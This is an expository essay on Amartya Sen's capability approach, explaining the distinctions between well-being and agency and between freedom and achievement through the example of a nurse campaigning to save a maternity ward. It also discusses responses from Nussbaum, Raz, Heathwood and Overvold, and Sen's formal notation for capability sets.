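# Sen's distinctions between well-being and agency, and between freedom and achievement

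## Functionings, capabilities and the four-part grid

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen distinguishes between a person's well-being, which is how well her own life is going, and her agency, which is how far she advances the goals she has reason to value, whether or not they benefit her. For both, he also distinguishes what she achieves from what she is free to achieve, which gives a grid of four measures. The grid belongs to the capability approach, a framework for judging people's lives by what they are able to do and be. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, the United Nations Development Programme has used the approach as a broader alternative to measures such as economic output per head.

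An example shows why four measures are useful. Ruth, a nurse, is campaigning against the closure of her town's maternity ward. She has no children and does not plan to have any. She gives the campaign her evenings and has spent most of her savings on it. She sleeps five hours a night, has put off treatment for a bad back and rarely sees her old friends. She knows what she is giving up and thinks the ward is worth it.

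Someone who wants to help Ruth must first decide what to look at. A helper who looks at her bank account would probably give her money. One who goes by her own report may find nothing to do, since Ruth says she is content. A doctor would look at her sleep and her back, and a fellow campaigner would ask how the ward is doing.

### Functionings and the capability set

Sen's basic unit is the functioning, which is something a person actually is or does, such as being well nourished or taking part in community life. Crocker (1995), in *Functioning and Capability*, explains the idea with Sen's favourite illustration, the bicycle. The bicycle is a commodity, riding it is a functioning, and whatever the rider feels, whether joy, boredom or fear, is distinct from both. A person can own a bicycle, and even sit on it while it moves, without riding it.

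Sen defines functionings broadly. In his account, the functionings involved in a single meal include choosing to eat, eating, enjoying the food (or not), digesting it, being nourished, and doing the work or play that nourishment makes possible. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who developed the other leading version of the approach, counts fewer things. She holds that pleasure accompanies a functioning rather than being a separate one, and that a sleeper's digestion is not a human functioning because it involves no choice. On Sen's broader definition, the state of Ruth's back bears on how her life is going even though she never chose it, and even if she has stopped noticing it.

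A person's capability set is all the combinations of functionings she could choose to have. In a passage that Crocker quotes, Sen defines it as "the set of functioning vectors within his or her reach", where a vector lists how far the person achieves each kind of functioning. The life she actually leads is represented by one vector in the set. People with the same set may choose different lives. People can also end up in the same condition despite having very different sets, as in Crocker's example of a Somali refugee and an Irish hunger striker. Both are severely undernourished, but the hunger striker could eat.

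"Could choose" refers to a real opportunity, not just a legal one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a citizen who has every right to vote but lacks the capability, because she lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and has no transport. The same entry explains why the set contains combinations rather than single items. A poor single parent may be able to hold a job that feeds the family, and may be able to stay home and look after the children properly, but be unable to do both. A list of separate opportunities would include each option without showing that the parent can have only one at a time. Ruth has a milder version of this problem. She can campaign every evening or sleep eight hours a night, but she can't do both.

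### Why income, resources and satisfaction were too little

Sen arrived at capabilities by asking what a society should equalize if it wants to treat people as equals. In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) tested three answers on one case, a disabled person who gets half as much utility from any given income as an able-bodied person. Utility here means pleasure or the satisfaction of desire.

Utilitarians seek the largest sum of utility. Suppose there are 100 units of income to divide between two people, and that the able-bodied person's utility is the square root of his income, while the disabled person's is half the square root of his. The sum is largest when the disabled person has 20 units and the other has 80, because one more unit would then add equally to either person's utility. The disabled person is worse off both because he gets less utility from a given income and because he receives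 less income. Sen recognised that a person with low total utility does not always gain less from an extra unit, and that utilitarians would also favour him where he gains more. He objected that the utilitarian rule does not guarantee this.

A society that equalizes total utility would do the reverse. With the same numbers, it would give the disabled person 80 units and the other person 20, so that both have the same utility.

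The third answer came from the political philosopher John Rawls, who judged how well off people are by their "primary goods": rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. Two people with the same primary goods count as equally well off, so the disability makes no difference to anyone's share. Rawls defended leaving such cases aside, arguing that hard cases can distract moral judgment by arousing pity and anxiety. Sen answered that hard cases exist, and that leaving them out for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake. He also argued that the problem extends beyond hard cases. People's needs differ with health, climate, place, working conditions, temperament and body size, so a measure based only on goods will misjudge a great many people. Sen saw an element of "fetishism" in Rawls's approach because it treated goods as advantage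 itself, whereas advantage is a relation between a person and goods.

So far, the disabled person does well under only one of the three rules, which equalizes total utility. Sen then supposed that the man is no less happy than anyone else, because he has a cheerful disposition, low aspirations, or a religious faith that reconciles him to his lot. His total utility is no longer low, an extra unit of income still does less for him than for others, and he has the same primary goods as everyone else. None of the three rules now gives him any special claim, though he still cannot move about. Sen argued that if he nonetheless has needs that others should meet, the reason must be what he is unable to do. Sen called what the three rules leave out "basic capabilities", and gave as further examples the ability to meet one's nutritional requirements, to have clothing and shelter, and to take part in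 the social life of the community.

This argument from a case persuades only those who share the judgment about the case, and Sen himself put it conditionally. People who hold that only how a life feels matters can reply that the contented man needs no help, and *Equality of What?* contains no proof that would persuade them. But most people do not hold that view, and anyone who thinks the man still has a claim must look at something other than his goods and his mood. Sen's later work extended the point from one cheerful man to whole groups who scale down their desires under lasting hardship, a phenomenon called adaptive preferences.

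The argument against goods is stronger, since it doesn't depend on how we judge the contented man. It rests on conversion differences, meaning that people can get different amounts of functioning out of the same resources. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts the causes into personal, social and environmental ones. For example, how much mobility a woman gets from a bicycle depends on her physical condition, whether she ever learned to ride, whether local custom allows women to cycle, and the roads. For food, Crocker (2008), in *Critique of Alternatives*, gives Sen's own longer list, which includes metabolic rate, body size, age, sex, pregnancy, activity, climate, parasites, access to medical care and knowledge of nutrition. A wrestler needs more food than an infant, and a wrestler with parasites needs more than a healthy one of the same build.

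Sen thought that income and satisfaction both matter, but that neither is a full measure of well-being. Nobody can be well nourished without food, and a person's resources are often decent evidence of what she can do. Feeling happy is itself a functioning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person without legs who is delighted with a bicycle. She has a resource and enjoys having it, but she still has no transport. Similarly, Ruth's helper can count her contentment as one good thing in her life without taking it to settle the question of her back.

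### The four measures

A complete list of Ruth's functionings would omit what she cares about most and is devoting her life to, which is keeping the town's maternity ward open. Whether the ward stays open is a fact about the town and its hospital, not something Ruth is or does. Since she will never use the ward, its survival need not make her own life go any better. A helper who looked only at her functionings and capabilities would have a good account of her life but would miss this goal.

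Sen's remedy was to separate well-being from agency and then divide each into achievement and freedom. He states this compactly in *Capability and Well Being* (Sen, 1993), and *Capabilities, freedom and human development* (Bagchi, 1999) reproduces the passage. Each cell below gives the definition and then an example from Ruth's case.

| | Achievement | Freedom to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | Well-being achievement: how well the person's own life is going, judged by her functionings. Ruth sleeps five hours a night and her back hurts. | Well-being freedom: her real opportunity to have a life that goes well for her, represented by her capability set. Ruth could stop campaigning, sleep eight hours and have her back treated. |
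| Agency | Agency achievement: how far her agency goals are realized. The hospital has postponed the closure by a year. | Agency freedom: her real opportunity to bring about her agency goals. Ruth can speak at public hearings and collect signatures without risking her job. |

Agency goals are all the considered goals a person has reason to pursue, whether or not they benefit her. Ruth has reason to want to be healthy, so her agency goals include her own well-being as well as the ward. Her bad back therefore lowers both her well-being achievement and her agency achievement, though in her agency achievement it is one consideration among several and the ward may outweigh it. The well-being row of the table includes the ward only so far as it affects Ruth's own life.

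The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with someone who gives up a promising career to fight for global justice. The work takes her to some of the most insecure places on earth and brings no steady income. She is worse off than she would have been in the career, but she values the freedom to make that choice because it expresses her agency. Most real cases are less clear-cut. Taking part in community life is a functioning, so a campaign like Ruth's can add to her well-being, through company or the satisfaction of doing something well. The result she campaigns for is not one of her functionings.

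Well-being freedom corresponds to capability in the narrow sense. In everyday English, Ruth's power to influence the hospital would also count as a capability, but in Sen's scheme it falls under agency freedom so far as it concerns the fate of the ward. According to Bagchi, the philosopher G. A. Cohen complained that Sen used "capabilities" both for what people have attained and for what they could attain. Bagchi recommends keeping the word for the second meaning, which agrees with the table. He gives the example of a poet starving in a garret, who has the capability to be well fed if he could eat properly whenever he chose.

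### How the distinctions developed

The grid came some years after *Equality of What?*, the Tanner Lecture Sen gave at Stanford University in May 1979. He did not yet separate well-being from agency in the lecture, but he did note that some moral claims have nothing to do with how well off a person is. In his example, a woman who demands the same pay as the men beside her may argue that she does the same work, not that she has a lower level of well-being. He set such claims aside for the rest of the lecture and argued about needs.

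The separation of well-being from agency is the subject of Sen's 1984 Dewey Lectures, published in the *Journal of Philosophy* in April 1985 as *Well-being, Agency and Freedom* (Sen 1985). The first lecture deals mainly with what kinds of information a moral judgment may use, the second with well-being and the third with agency. In the abstract, Sen describes well-being and agency as two perspectives on a person, "neither of which can subsume the other". This means more than that the two sometimes differ, since even a complete account of a person's well-being would omit something that matters about her agency, and an account of her agency cannot replace one of her well-being.

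Sen returned to the scheme in the fourth chapter of *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), in "Capability and Well-Being" (1993), and in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). His idea of agency changed over this period. Crocker (2008), in *Agency, functioning, and capability*, traces a change from an empirical concept of what motivates people to an ethical ideal of autonomy and action. The difference matters when reading the early texts, because a goal that motivates a person is not always one she has reason to pursue. The definition in the table uses the later, more demanding notion.

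In the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Capability Approach*, Robeyns and Byskov (2025) define capabilities as the doings and beings that people can achieve if they so choose, and functionings as capabilities that a person has realized. Theorists disagree about whether "capability" should cover only good things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy limits a person's capability to valuable functionings, but the 2020 revision of the Stanford entry reported the argument that researchers who study domestic violence have to ask whether husbands are able to commit it, which is a capability that nobody should value. If the term covers bad options as well as good ones, Ruth's capability set includes lives of illness and exhaustion as well as comfortable ones, so a longer list of options does not by itself mean more well-being freedom.

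Agency has a smaller place in this literature than the table might suggest. *The Capability Approach*, in the abstract of its 2025 revision, identifies the approach by the claims that the freedom to achieve well-being is of primary moral importance and that well-being should be understood in terms of capabilities and functionings. Both claims belong to the upper row, on well-being. Crocker complained in 2008 that writers on Sen often underemphasize or completely neglect the distinction between agency and well-being. When recent authors write "capability" without qualification, they usually mean well-being freedom. The reasons someone in Ruth's position has for campaigning appear only in the lower row, on agency.

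## Well-being and agency as two aspects of a person

Someone could accept the upper row of the table but think the lower one is unnecessary. Ruth cares about the maternity ward more than anything else, so perhaps its survival is just one of the things that make her life go well. If so, a careful account of her well-being would already include the ward, and agency would be another name for part of her well-being.

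Sen rejects this, and his reasons fit into a short argument:

- People have goals other than their own good.
- How far they succeed in those goals matters when we assess how they are doing.
- Success in such a goal need not make the person's own life go any better.
- An assessment of her well-being alone therefore leaves out something that matters about her.

In his Dewey Lectures, Sen claims that neither perspective can be reduced to the other. These premises show only that agency cannot be reduced to well-being. To show that well-being cannot be reduced to agency, he also needs the premise that a person's well-being matters even when she gives it no weight. Suppose Ruth stopped caring about her back. Treatment would then serve none of her goals, and a list of those goals and how they turned out would not mention her back. But it would still hurt, and her friends would still have a reason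 to want her to see a doctor.

### Sympathy and commitment

A long tradition in economics did without the seemingly obvious premise that people have goals other than their own good. *Rational Fools* (Sen 1977) begins with the economist Francis Edgeworth, who in 1881 made it the first principle of economics that self-interest alone moves every agent. Edgeworth did not believe this of people in general. He thought the typical person of his century was an "impure egoist", and he applied the principle to war and contracts, where he expected moral feeling to count for little. He defended it mainly against utilitarianism, the idea that people act for the good of all. Sen replied that there are many groups between oneself and everybody, such as families, friends, local communities and social classes. Ruth's concern for her town is concern for a group of this kind.

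Other economists have made egoism true by definition. They infer what a person prefers from what she chooses, and define her utility as a number that is higher for whatever she prefers. Ruth chooses an evening of campaigning over eight hours of sleep, so campaigning has the higher utility for her. As long as her choices are consistent, she maximizes her own utility whatever she does, and so does a complete egoist or a complete altruist. Sen called this "definitional egoism". It gives the name "utility" to whatever Ruth chooses, so it doesn't show that she has no goals beyond her own good. Nor does utility in this sense measure her well-being, such as the condition of her back. In Sen's view a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, and personal welfare may be just one of them.

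He then divided concern for others into sympathy and commitment. Sympathy makes one's own well-being depend on how others are doing. Commitment is acting for a goal without regard to one's own well-being, or at its expense. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes his example of learning that other people are being tortured. This is a case of sympathy if the knowledge makes you sick, and of commitment if you feel no worse off but think the torture wrong and are ready to do something to stop it. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, compare both with narrow self-interest, in which a person seeks her own welfare, which depends only on the goods she enjoys herself.

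Ruth feels sympathy for her pregnant neighbour and lies awake thinking of her in labour on the hour's drive to the next hospital. She also has a commitment to keeping the ward open, and would go on campaigning even after taking a pill that ended all her distress about the ward but had no effect on the closure. If she were campaigning only to stop feeling bad, the pill would do just as well as a victory.

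A person can act from commitment without losing anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on altruism distinguishes purely altruistic acts, which have no self-interested motive, from self-sacrifice, which involves some loss. For example, a man who is too ill to use his theatre ticket loses nothing by ringing the box office so that somebody else can have the seat.

Sen did not always define commitment in the same way. In "Rational Fools" he was explaining why people act, so he defined it by motive. In his later Tanner Lectures, *The Standard of Living* (Sen 1985), he counted an act as commitment when it brings the person no benefit on balance, and said in a note that he was now looking at effects rather than motives. The two tests can give different results. If Ruth's enjoyment of the other campaigners' company outweighed her lost sleep and bad back, her campaign would pass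 the test of motive but fail the test of effects. Sen needs the test of effects to show that well-being and agency are separate, because noble motives alone would not show that a person can achieve her goals while her own life goes badly.

Commitment departs further from some parts of the economists' picture than from others. *Commitment, Identity, and Collective Intentionality* sets out three assumptions that Sen found in that picture. "Self-centred welfare" means that a person's welfare depends only on what she herself has. "Self-welfare goal" means that her only goal is to maximize her own welfare, and "self-goal choice" means that her choices serve only her own goals. Sympathy contradicts self-centred welfare but is compatible with the other two, since a person whose welfare depends on her neighbour's may still pursue only her own. Ruth's commitment to the ward contradicts the self-welfare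 goal.

Sen (2005) went further in *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, arguing that people can follow rules that take them beyond pursuing their own goals, including their unselfish ones. Suppose someone sends Ruth an embarrassing private letter that the hospital's director wrote. Publishing it would help the ward, but she throws it away because using it would be unfair. Her restraint is a commitment, but it sets back the goal she cares about most. It would be odd to count "fighting fairly" as another of her goals, since she isn't trying to bring about as much fairness as possible. So agency achievement covers most of what Sen means by commitment, but probably not all of it.

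### Why success in a goal need not benefit the person

In the Tanner Lectures Sen argues that economists confuse choosing with benefiting. People do things for national pride, for the glory of a football team or for the benefit of a great aunt, and any effect on their own well-being may be secondary. He grants that failing at any aim usually hurts, because disappointment and frustration make a life worse, but he argues that the hurt is a poor measure of what the person was trying to achieve. If the ward closes, Ruth may be miserable for some months, but most of her failure is that the town will have no maternity ward for decades, which is what she wanted to prevent.

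The remaining premise, that success in such goals matters to an assessment of the person, is easier to attack. A critic may say that the ward's survival is good for the town and belongs in an account of the town, and may ask why it should also appear in an account of Ruth.

Sen gives the example of a person who fights successfully for a cause at great personal sacrifice, perhaps giving her life. He calls this a great agency achievement without a corresponding achievement of well-being. Most people would think that recording only her early death describes her poorly. Keleher (2014), in *Sen and Nussbaum*, adds a reason for the distinction that does not depend on heroism. On Sen's view, each aspect of a person calls for respect from other people and from institutions, often in the form of aid or protection. A helper who gave Ruth a week's holiday on the date of the public hearing would take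 care of her health but ignore what she is trying to do.

These replies are convincing when the person worked to achieve her goal, but weaker when it came about without her, which Sen also counts as a kind of agency success. If a rich stranger had saved the ward before Ruth heard of any threat to it, the critic would have a stronger case for counting the result only as a gain for the town.

### The three circles

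In the same lectures Sen distinguishes well-being from a still narrower notion, the standard of living. He credits the philosopher Bernard Williams with suggesting how to compare these two with agency achievement. Well-being is what remains of agency achievement after leaving out commitments, and the standard of living is what remains after also leaving out sympathies, antipathies and any other influence on well-being from outside the person's own life. Sen finds the distinction between well-being and the standard of living in a rock edict of the emperor Asoka from the third century BC, according to which people who are themselves well provided for are still injured when misfortune befalls their friends and relations.

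Crocker draws this as three concentric circles, in a passage that Keleher quotes. The outer circle is agency and covers all the actions, or ways of life, that a person chooses autonomously. The middle circle is well-being and covers the choices that make her own life go better or worse. The innermost circle is the standard of living and covers the parts of her well-being, such as nutrition and health, that come from her own condition rather than from her response to other people's. Ruth's back and her sleep belong in the innermost circle. Her distress over her neighbour belongs in the middle circle, because it makes her life worse although nothing is wrong with her own circumstances. The fate of the ward itself belongs only in the outer circle.

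Nested circles suggest that agency contains well-being, which Sen denies. The drawing is accurate for a person who has her own well-being among her goals, as Ruth does. It fits less well when someone has stopped caring about herself or cannot control her well-being. Crocker adds that far too many people do not control their own well-being and living standards, and Keleher extends the point to people who are ill, grief-stricken or socially oppressed. An incurable illness that nobody chose still makes a person's life go worse, so it belongs in an account of her well-being.

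### If getting what you want is what benefits you

The desire theory of well-being poses a serious challenge to Sen's argument. In its simplest form, which Heathwood states in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, getting what you want is good in itself for you and not getting it is bad. Most desire theorists would add that stronger desires count for more. Ruth very much wants the ward to stay open, so on this theory she benefits a great deal if it does. Her agency and her well-being would then seem to rise and fall together.

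In 1980 the philosopher Mark Overvold argued that desire theories of well-being make self-sacrifice impossible. An act of self-sacrifice has to be voluntary, the person has to know what she is doing, and some alternative has to be better for her. But a voluntary act is what she most wants to do. If she is fully informed, then on these theories what she most wants is best for her, so no alternative can be better. In *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, Heathwood (2011) lists many philosophers who have accepted this objection or one like it, and includes Sen's complaint about definitional egoism as an early version.

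In Overvold's example, a father wants more than anything else to send his four sons to an expensive private college. He is not rich, but he has a very large life insurance policy. After thinking it over, he kills himself and makes it look like an accident. All four sons complete their education and go on to happy lives. Heathwood adds that, had the father lived, he would have failed to raise the money and occasionally felt guilty about it, but he would have got over it and had a long and satisfying life. His sons would have done decently without college. The father foresees all this and prefers to die. He plainly sacrifices himself, yet he did what was best for himself according to any theory that defines the best life for him as the one he prefers when fully informed.

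Overvold proposed to repair the theory by restricting which desires count. According to Brandt, in *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice*, the repaired version counts only desires whose satisfaction involves the person being alive at the time. The sons' education then does not benefit their dead father. Brandt found the restriction counterintuitive. Heathwood objects that it also excludes too many desires. In his view, if what you want most tonight is for your team to win, and it wins, something has gone well for you.

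Heathwood's own reply excludes no desires but counts them differently. The theory Overvold criticizes ranks whole lives by which one the person prefers now. For each possible life, Heathwood adds up the desires that would be satisfied in it, including desires the person does not yet have, and subtracts those that would be frustrated. The life with the higher balance is better, even if she prefers another when she chooses.

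In an invented example, the father's wish for his sons' education has a weight of 50, and the frustrations of his last hours have a weight of 20. If he dies, his balance from then on is 50 − 20 = 30. If he lives, his wish goes unmet, which subtracts 50, but his remaining decades bring him satisfied desires with a net weight of 300, so his balance is 250. He prefers the life with a balance of 30 to the one with a balance of 250, so his choice is a sacrifice.

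Heathwood argues that people can vividly understand these totals and still prefer the lower one. Someone may know that a trip to the dentist would satisfy more of his desires in the long run and still prefer to stay at home. Such a preference doesn't require weakness of will. Heathwood imagines an evil genius who offers a good Samaritan two options. She can have a life of decadence, which she will come to want, while everyone else is miserable, or a life of toil, which she will hate, while everyone else flourishes. She picks the toil, knowing that it will satisfy fewer of her own desires.

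The father gives up a long future. Heathwood also considers a case with no future loss. Alice badly wants to go dancing with her friends on Friday, but she thinks she ought to help at a soup kitchen, so she spends the evening there. It seems that she must want to be there more than at the disco. If so, the desire theory implies that she has given up nothing. Heathwood replies that at the disco Alice would have had and satisfied new desires, for the song that was playing and for the person she was dancing with, so her balance of desire satisfaction might well have been higher there. If a critic stipulates that she would have spent the whole evening at the disco wishing she were at the soup kitchen, Heathwood says it's no longer clear that she sacrificed anything.

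His later work moves somewhat closer to Sen. In *Which Desires Are Relevant To Well-being?*, Heathwood (2019) distinguishes what a person is merely disposed to try to get from what genuinely attracts her, and ties well-being to genuine attraction. If Alice goes to the soup kitchen purely because she thinks she should, getting there need not add to her well-being. That is close to what Sen would say about a commitment.

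Heathwood does show that a desire theory can allow for self-sacrifice, and this supports Sen's distinction more than it undermines it. Even on a desire theory, the option that best serves a person's considered goals can differ from the option that is best for her. On Heathwood's account, well-being depends on all the desires of a whole life, with no special weight for present ones, whereas Ruth's agency goals are what she stands for now.

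Sen's view still differs from the desire theory in Ruth's case. Suppose that if she gave up the campaign, she would sleep well and recover, but would spend every evening wishing she had gone on. If that wish were strong enough, the desire theory would imply that campaigning is better for her, despite her back trouble. Sen would look at her functionings, including her regret, but would not let the strength of her wish decide the matter.

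Derek Parfit challenged the desire theory in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with a case often called the stranger on the train. You meet a stranger who has a disease that doctors believe is fatal. You feel for him and strongly want him to recover. You never meet again, and he is later cured without your hearing of it. On an unrestricted desire theory, his cure makes your life go better, which Parfit found implausible. He discussed a narrower theory that counts only desires about one's own life. Heathwood, in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (2006), instead proposes that a satisfied desire benefits you only if you believe that you are getting what you want. On this view, the stranger's cure doesn't benefit you, because you never hear of it.

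Either remedy supports Sen's distinction between well-being and agency. On Parfit's narrower theory, the ward benefits Ruth only to the extent that her desire is about her own life, such as a desire to be someone whose campaign succeeds. On Heathwood's, it benefits her only while she believes it is open. If she dies in the week before the hospital gives in, she achieves her goal but gains nothing by it. A desire theorist can avoid this result by keeping the theory unrestricted, but must then accept that the stranger's recovery improves your life.

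### Well-being as success in worthwhile goals

The philosopher Joseph Raz offers a stronger challenge to the separation, one that doesn't rely on desires. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) he argues that a person's well-being consists largely in success in her goals, provided the goals are worthwhile. People take up careers, friendships and causes because they think there are good reasons for them, and their lives go well when they pursue such things wholeheartedly and succeed. A person who gives thirty years to something worthless does not have a good life just because she succeeds at it. Meeting bodily needs also contributes to well-being, but it is only part of it.

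On this view, the ward's survival does make Ruth's life go better, because saving it is the main thing she is doing with her life. A follower of Raz might say it would be strange to tell her, on the day the hospital backs down, that this is splendid news for the town but makes her own life no better.

Some of the separation between well-being and agency survives. Ruth also hopes that a distant war will end, but she has never done anything about it and it plays no part in how she lives. Peace there would advance one of her considered goals without being a success in anything she has pursued. Overvold's father is also still a problem for merging the two completely. Sending his sons to college was his greatest goal, and a follower of Raz may say that he succeeded in it, but most people will still think that he lost something enormous by dying. And even where success improves Ruth's life, she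 wants the ward for the sake of the women who will give birth there, not for that improvement.

For Ruth, though, Raz's view would remove most of the difference between her well-being and her agency, because she is alive and working for a worthwhile cause that fills her days. The two would still differ most for people who die for their goals and for people whose goals depend on events in which they have no part.

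Raz also keeps a separate idea of self-interest, which he ties more closely to a person's bodily needs and comforts. It covers Ruth's sleep and her back but not the ward. So someone who follows Raz in calling the ward's survival part of Ruth's well-being still needs a way to say that she is wearing herself out for it, and will end up with a contrast much like Sen's under other names. The choice of names does not remove the conflict between Ruth's back and her campaign, but it does matter in practice, because people who promise to look after somebody's "well-being" will do different things depending on what they think the word includes.

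### Nussbaum's objection

Nussbaum accepts Sen's distinction between capabilities and functionings but declines to use the one between well-being and agency. She gives two reasons in *Women and Human Development* (2000), which Keleher quotes and discusses. She is not sure that the distinction adds any clarity, and thinks that "all the important distinctions can be captured as aspects of the capability/function distinction". She also worries that readers who know the word "well-being" from utilitarianism may picture a passive state of satisfaction and conclude that only agency involves activity. She wants people to see that living well is itself a matter of doing things.

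The worry that readers will take "well-being" to mean something passive is reasonable, but Sen's concept is not passive, because his functionings include activities as well as states. Keleher points out that philosophy is full of technical terms that need explaining, and doubts that some initial confusion is a good enough reason to give this one up.

On clarity, Keleher sets out the simpler scheme. A person has the capability for something when they are free to choose and achieve it, so capability already includes agency freedom. Agency achievements are the functionings that a person autonomously chooses and freely achieves. The hunger striker's fast, unlike the refugee's hunger, is therefore an agency achievement, and the two people's capabilities already reflect this difference.

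This works for fasting because fasting is something a person does. It works less well for the ward, whose survival is not one of Ruth's functionings in the original sense. Keleher deals with this by letting "functioning" cover all realized goals, including those that go beyond personal well-being. The word then covers both Ruth's sleep and the fate of a hospital department, so anyone who wants to know how Ruth herself is doing has to pick out the functionings that concern her own well-being. Keleher in effect concedes this when she says that people who follow Nussbaum may have to emphasize that only some capabilities enhance the person's own well-being. This is Sen's distinction, drawn within the list of capabilities. Crocker avoids the problem by treating functionings as well-being achievements only and agency achievement as separate, but Keleher thinks that Sen does not share this position.

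Crocker defends Sen mainly on the question of who decides which capabilities matter. He argues that Nussbaum has to reject the distinction between well-being and agency because of how her theory is structured. She starts from a philosopher's account of truly human functioning, sets out a list of central capabilities, and wants constitutions to guarantee them. In Crocker's view, this leaves citizens to work out how to specify and implement an ideal that somebody else has supplied. Sen lets the people concerned decide, through democratic deliberation, which capabilities to value and how to weigh them. Crocker therefore finds a richer idea of agency in Sen.

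Keleher replies that he underrates Nussbaum. Her list is open to revision, and she has revised it after years of discussion across cultures. It guarantees capabilities, not functionings, so nobody has to use every item. It also includes practical reason, the ability to form one's own conception of a good life and plan for it, and affiliation, which covers concern for other people and working with them. Keleher concludes that Sen and Nussbaum agree on the foundations and differ mostly in style and emphasis. Both want to give people more power over their lives by supporting them as agents and by expanding the valuable things they can do and be. She does not recommend either vocabulary over the other.

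She makes a good case that both of them value agency. But people who value the same things can still differ over whether to record them separately, and Sen has a practical reason for doing so. In a 2008 remark that Keleher cites, he accepts that well-being freedom and agency freedom can both count as capabilities, but wants to distinguish them because well-being freedom may be of more general interest for public policy, and agency freedom may matter more to the person's own sense of values. A health service has an obvious interest in whether Ruth could get her back treated, while her ability to save the ward mainly concerns her and her fellow campaigners. An official who had recorded both as "capability" would have to separate them before deciding what to do.

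### Who judges whether there is reason to value a goal

Agency goals are goals that a person has reason to pursue, and Sen repeats phrases such as "reason to value" throughout his work. He needs some such condition because without it, agency achievement would mean getting whatever one happens to want, and his own objections to desire would count against it. In the Tanner Lectures, Sen argues that people can desire things they do not value, and that "I value it because I desire it" gets the relation backwards. Adaptive preferences are a further difficulty. A nurse who has learned from years of bullying never to question the management might want nothing more than a quiet shift, and get it. If wanting were enough, she would be a more successful agent than Ruth.

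It is less clear who decides what a person has reason to value. In discussing the standard of living, Sen distinguishes self-evaluation, in which a person judges her position by her own values, from standard-evaluation, which uses values widely shared in her society. He thinks neither is better in general, since they suit different questions. Self-evaluation is the natural starting point for agency, because the goals are supposed to be the person's own. Sen also holds that a charge of paternalism requires showing that someone has overridden a person's own evaluation, not merely her pleasures, desires or choices. If Ruth feels like staying in bed but judges the hearing to be more important, a friend who drags her to it is acting in line with Ruth's evaluation.

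How much the condition excludes depends on how one reads it. On an undemanding reading, a goal qualifies if the person has chosen it autonomously and thinks she has reason to pursue it. Keleher seems to read it this way, since her examples of agency goals include good nourishment, protecting the environment, owning a sports car and the demise of one's enemies. This reading sets no objective standard for what is worth pursuing, and it excludes little besides compulsions and goals imposed by others.

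On a stricter reading, a person's goals count only if she would still value them after thinking hard and learning the relevant facts. In the Tanner Lectures, Sen describes these as what she would value "on serious and fearless reflection". The values are still her own, but she can be wrong about her goals and somebody else can be right. Suppose a safety review has found that the ward handles too few births for its staff to keep in practice, and that mothers and babies do better at the larger hospital an hour away. Ruth, who has not read the review, wants the ward to stay open because she wants births to be safe. A colleague could tell her that she has less reason to pursue her goal than she thinks, appealing only to values she already holds.

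The strictest reading makes reasons independent of what the person would think, even after reflection. The demise of one's enemies would then not count as an agency goal, however calmly someone had settled on it. This brings an objective standard into agency, much like Raz's requirement that goals be worthwhile. But if having a reason were enough to make something an agency goal, other people could add Ruth's health to her goals against her will, since she has good reason to look after her back whether or not she cares about it. They could then claim to be serving her agency when they stopped her from campaigning. Sen's definition prevents this as long as one keeps both its parts, which require that the person has considered and adopted the goal and that she has reason for it. The requirement of reason can then only remove goals from her list.

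Sen's writings fit the middle reading best. In *Rationality and Freedom* (2002), he describes rationality as subjecting one's choices, including one's objectives and values, to reasoned scrutiny, but he does not list approved goals. Keleher describes how, on Sen's account, communities decide through democratic deliberation which capabilities to value. This settles what a public body should promote, but not what each member has reason to pursue. If a town council votes that the ward is a waste of money, Ruth may still have as much reason to want it as before.

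The middle reading still allows outsiders to question a person's goals, and they can abuse this. Anyone can claim that Ruth would give up the campaign if she thought about it properly. To support this claim, a critic has to point to a fact she has missed or to something she values more than the campaign, as the colleague with the safety review can. A critic who can only say that a sensible person would prefer a healthy back is telling Ruth what he would choose in her place.

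## Freedom and achievement

Ruth could have her back treated but has decided to wait. Suppose the clinic now stops taking patients until next year, and she would not have gone before then anyway. Her back, her sleep and her evenings are the same as they would have been. If she has still lost something, an option can matter to a person who never takes it, and her freedom should be recorded separately from her achievements. If she has lost nothing, freedom is worth recording only as a guide to what people will achieve.

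### The capability set in symbols

Sen needed an exact description of what a person could have done, as well as of what she did. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) he wrote the steps from goods to functionings as

bᵢ = fᵢ(c(xᵢ))

where the small i marks whatever varies from person to person.

- xᵢ is the bundle of goods that person i has, such as food, a bicycle or a bus pass.
- c turns goods into their characteristics, meaning their useful properties. A bicycle, for instance, offers transport. The function c has no small i because a bicycle has the same properties whoever owns it.
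- fᵢ is one way in which the person can use those properties, given her body, her skills and her surroundings.
- bᵢ is the bundle of functionings that results.

The step from goods to characteristics came from consumer theory. In *Freedom of Choice*, Sen (1987) credits it to economists such as W. M. Gorman and Kelvin Lancaster. Sen added the second step, fᵢ, to allow for differences in how people convert characteristics into functionings.

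The capability set collects every bundle of functionings within the person's reach:

Qᵢ(Xᵢ) = { bᵢ : bᵢ = fᵢ(c(xᵢ)) for some fᵢ in Fᵢ and some xᵢ in Xᵢ }

Here Xᵢ contains all the bundles of goods she could get, Fᵢ contains all the ways she could use goods, and the curly brackets mean "the set of all". Each member of Qᵢ is what she would do and be if she used one bundle from Xᵢ in one of the ways in Fᵢ.

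Suppose Ruth can afford either a bus pass or the hire of a bicycle, and this evening she wants to attend a hearing across town and see her friends, who live nearby. Because of her bad back, she can cycle to her friends but not to the hearing. The bus would take her to either, but it doesn't run often enough for her to do both. Her set contains an evening at the hearing, an evening with friends and an evening at home. Her neighbour has the same money and a healthy back, so she can cycle to the hearing and then to the friends. Her set also contains an evening with both. The two women have the same Xᵢ, and c is the same for everyone, so the difference between their sets comes entirely from Fᵢ.

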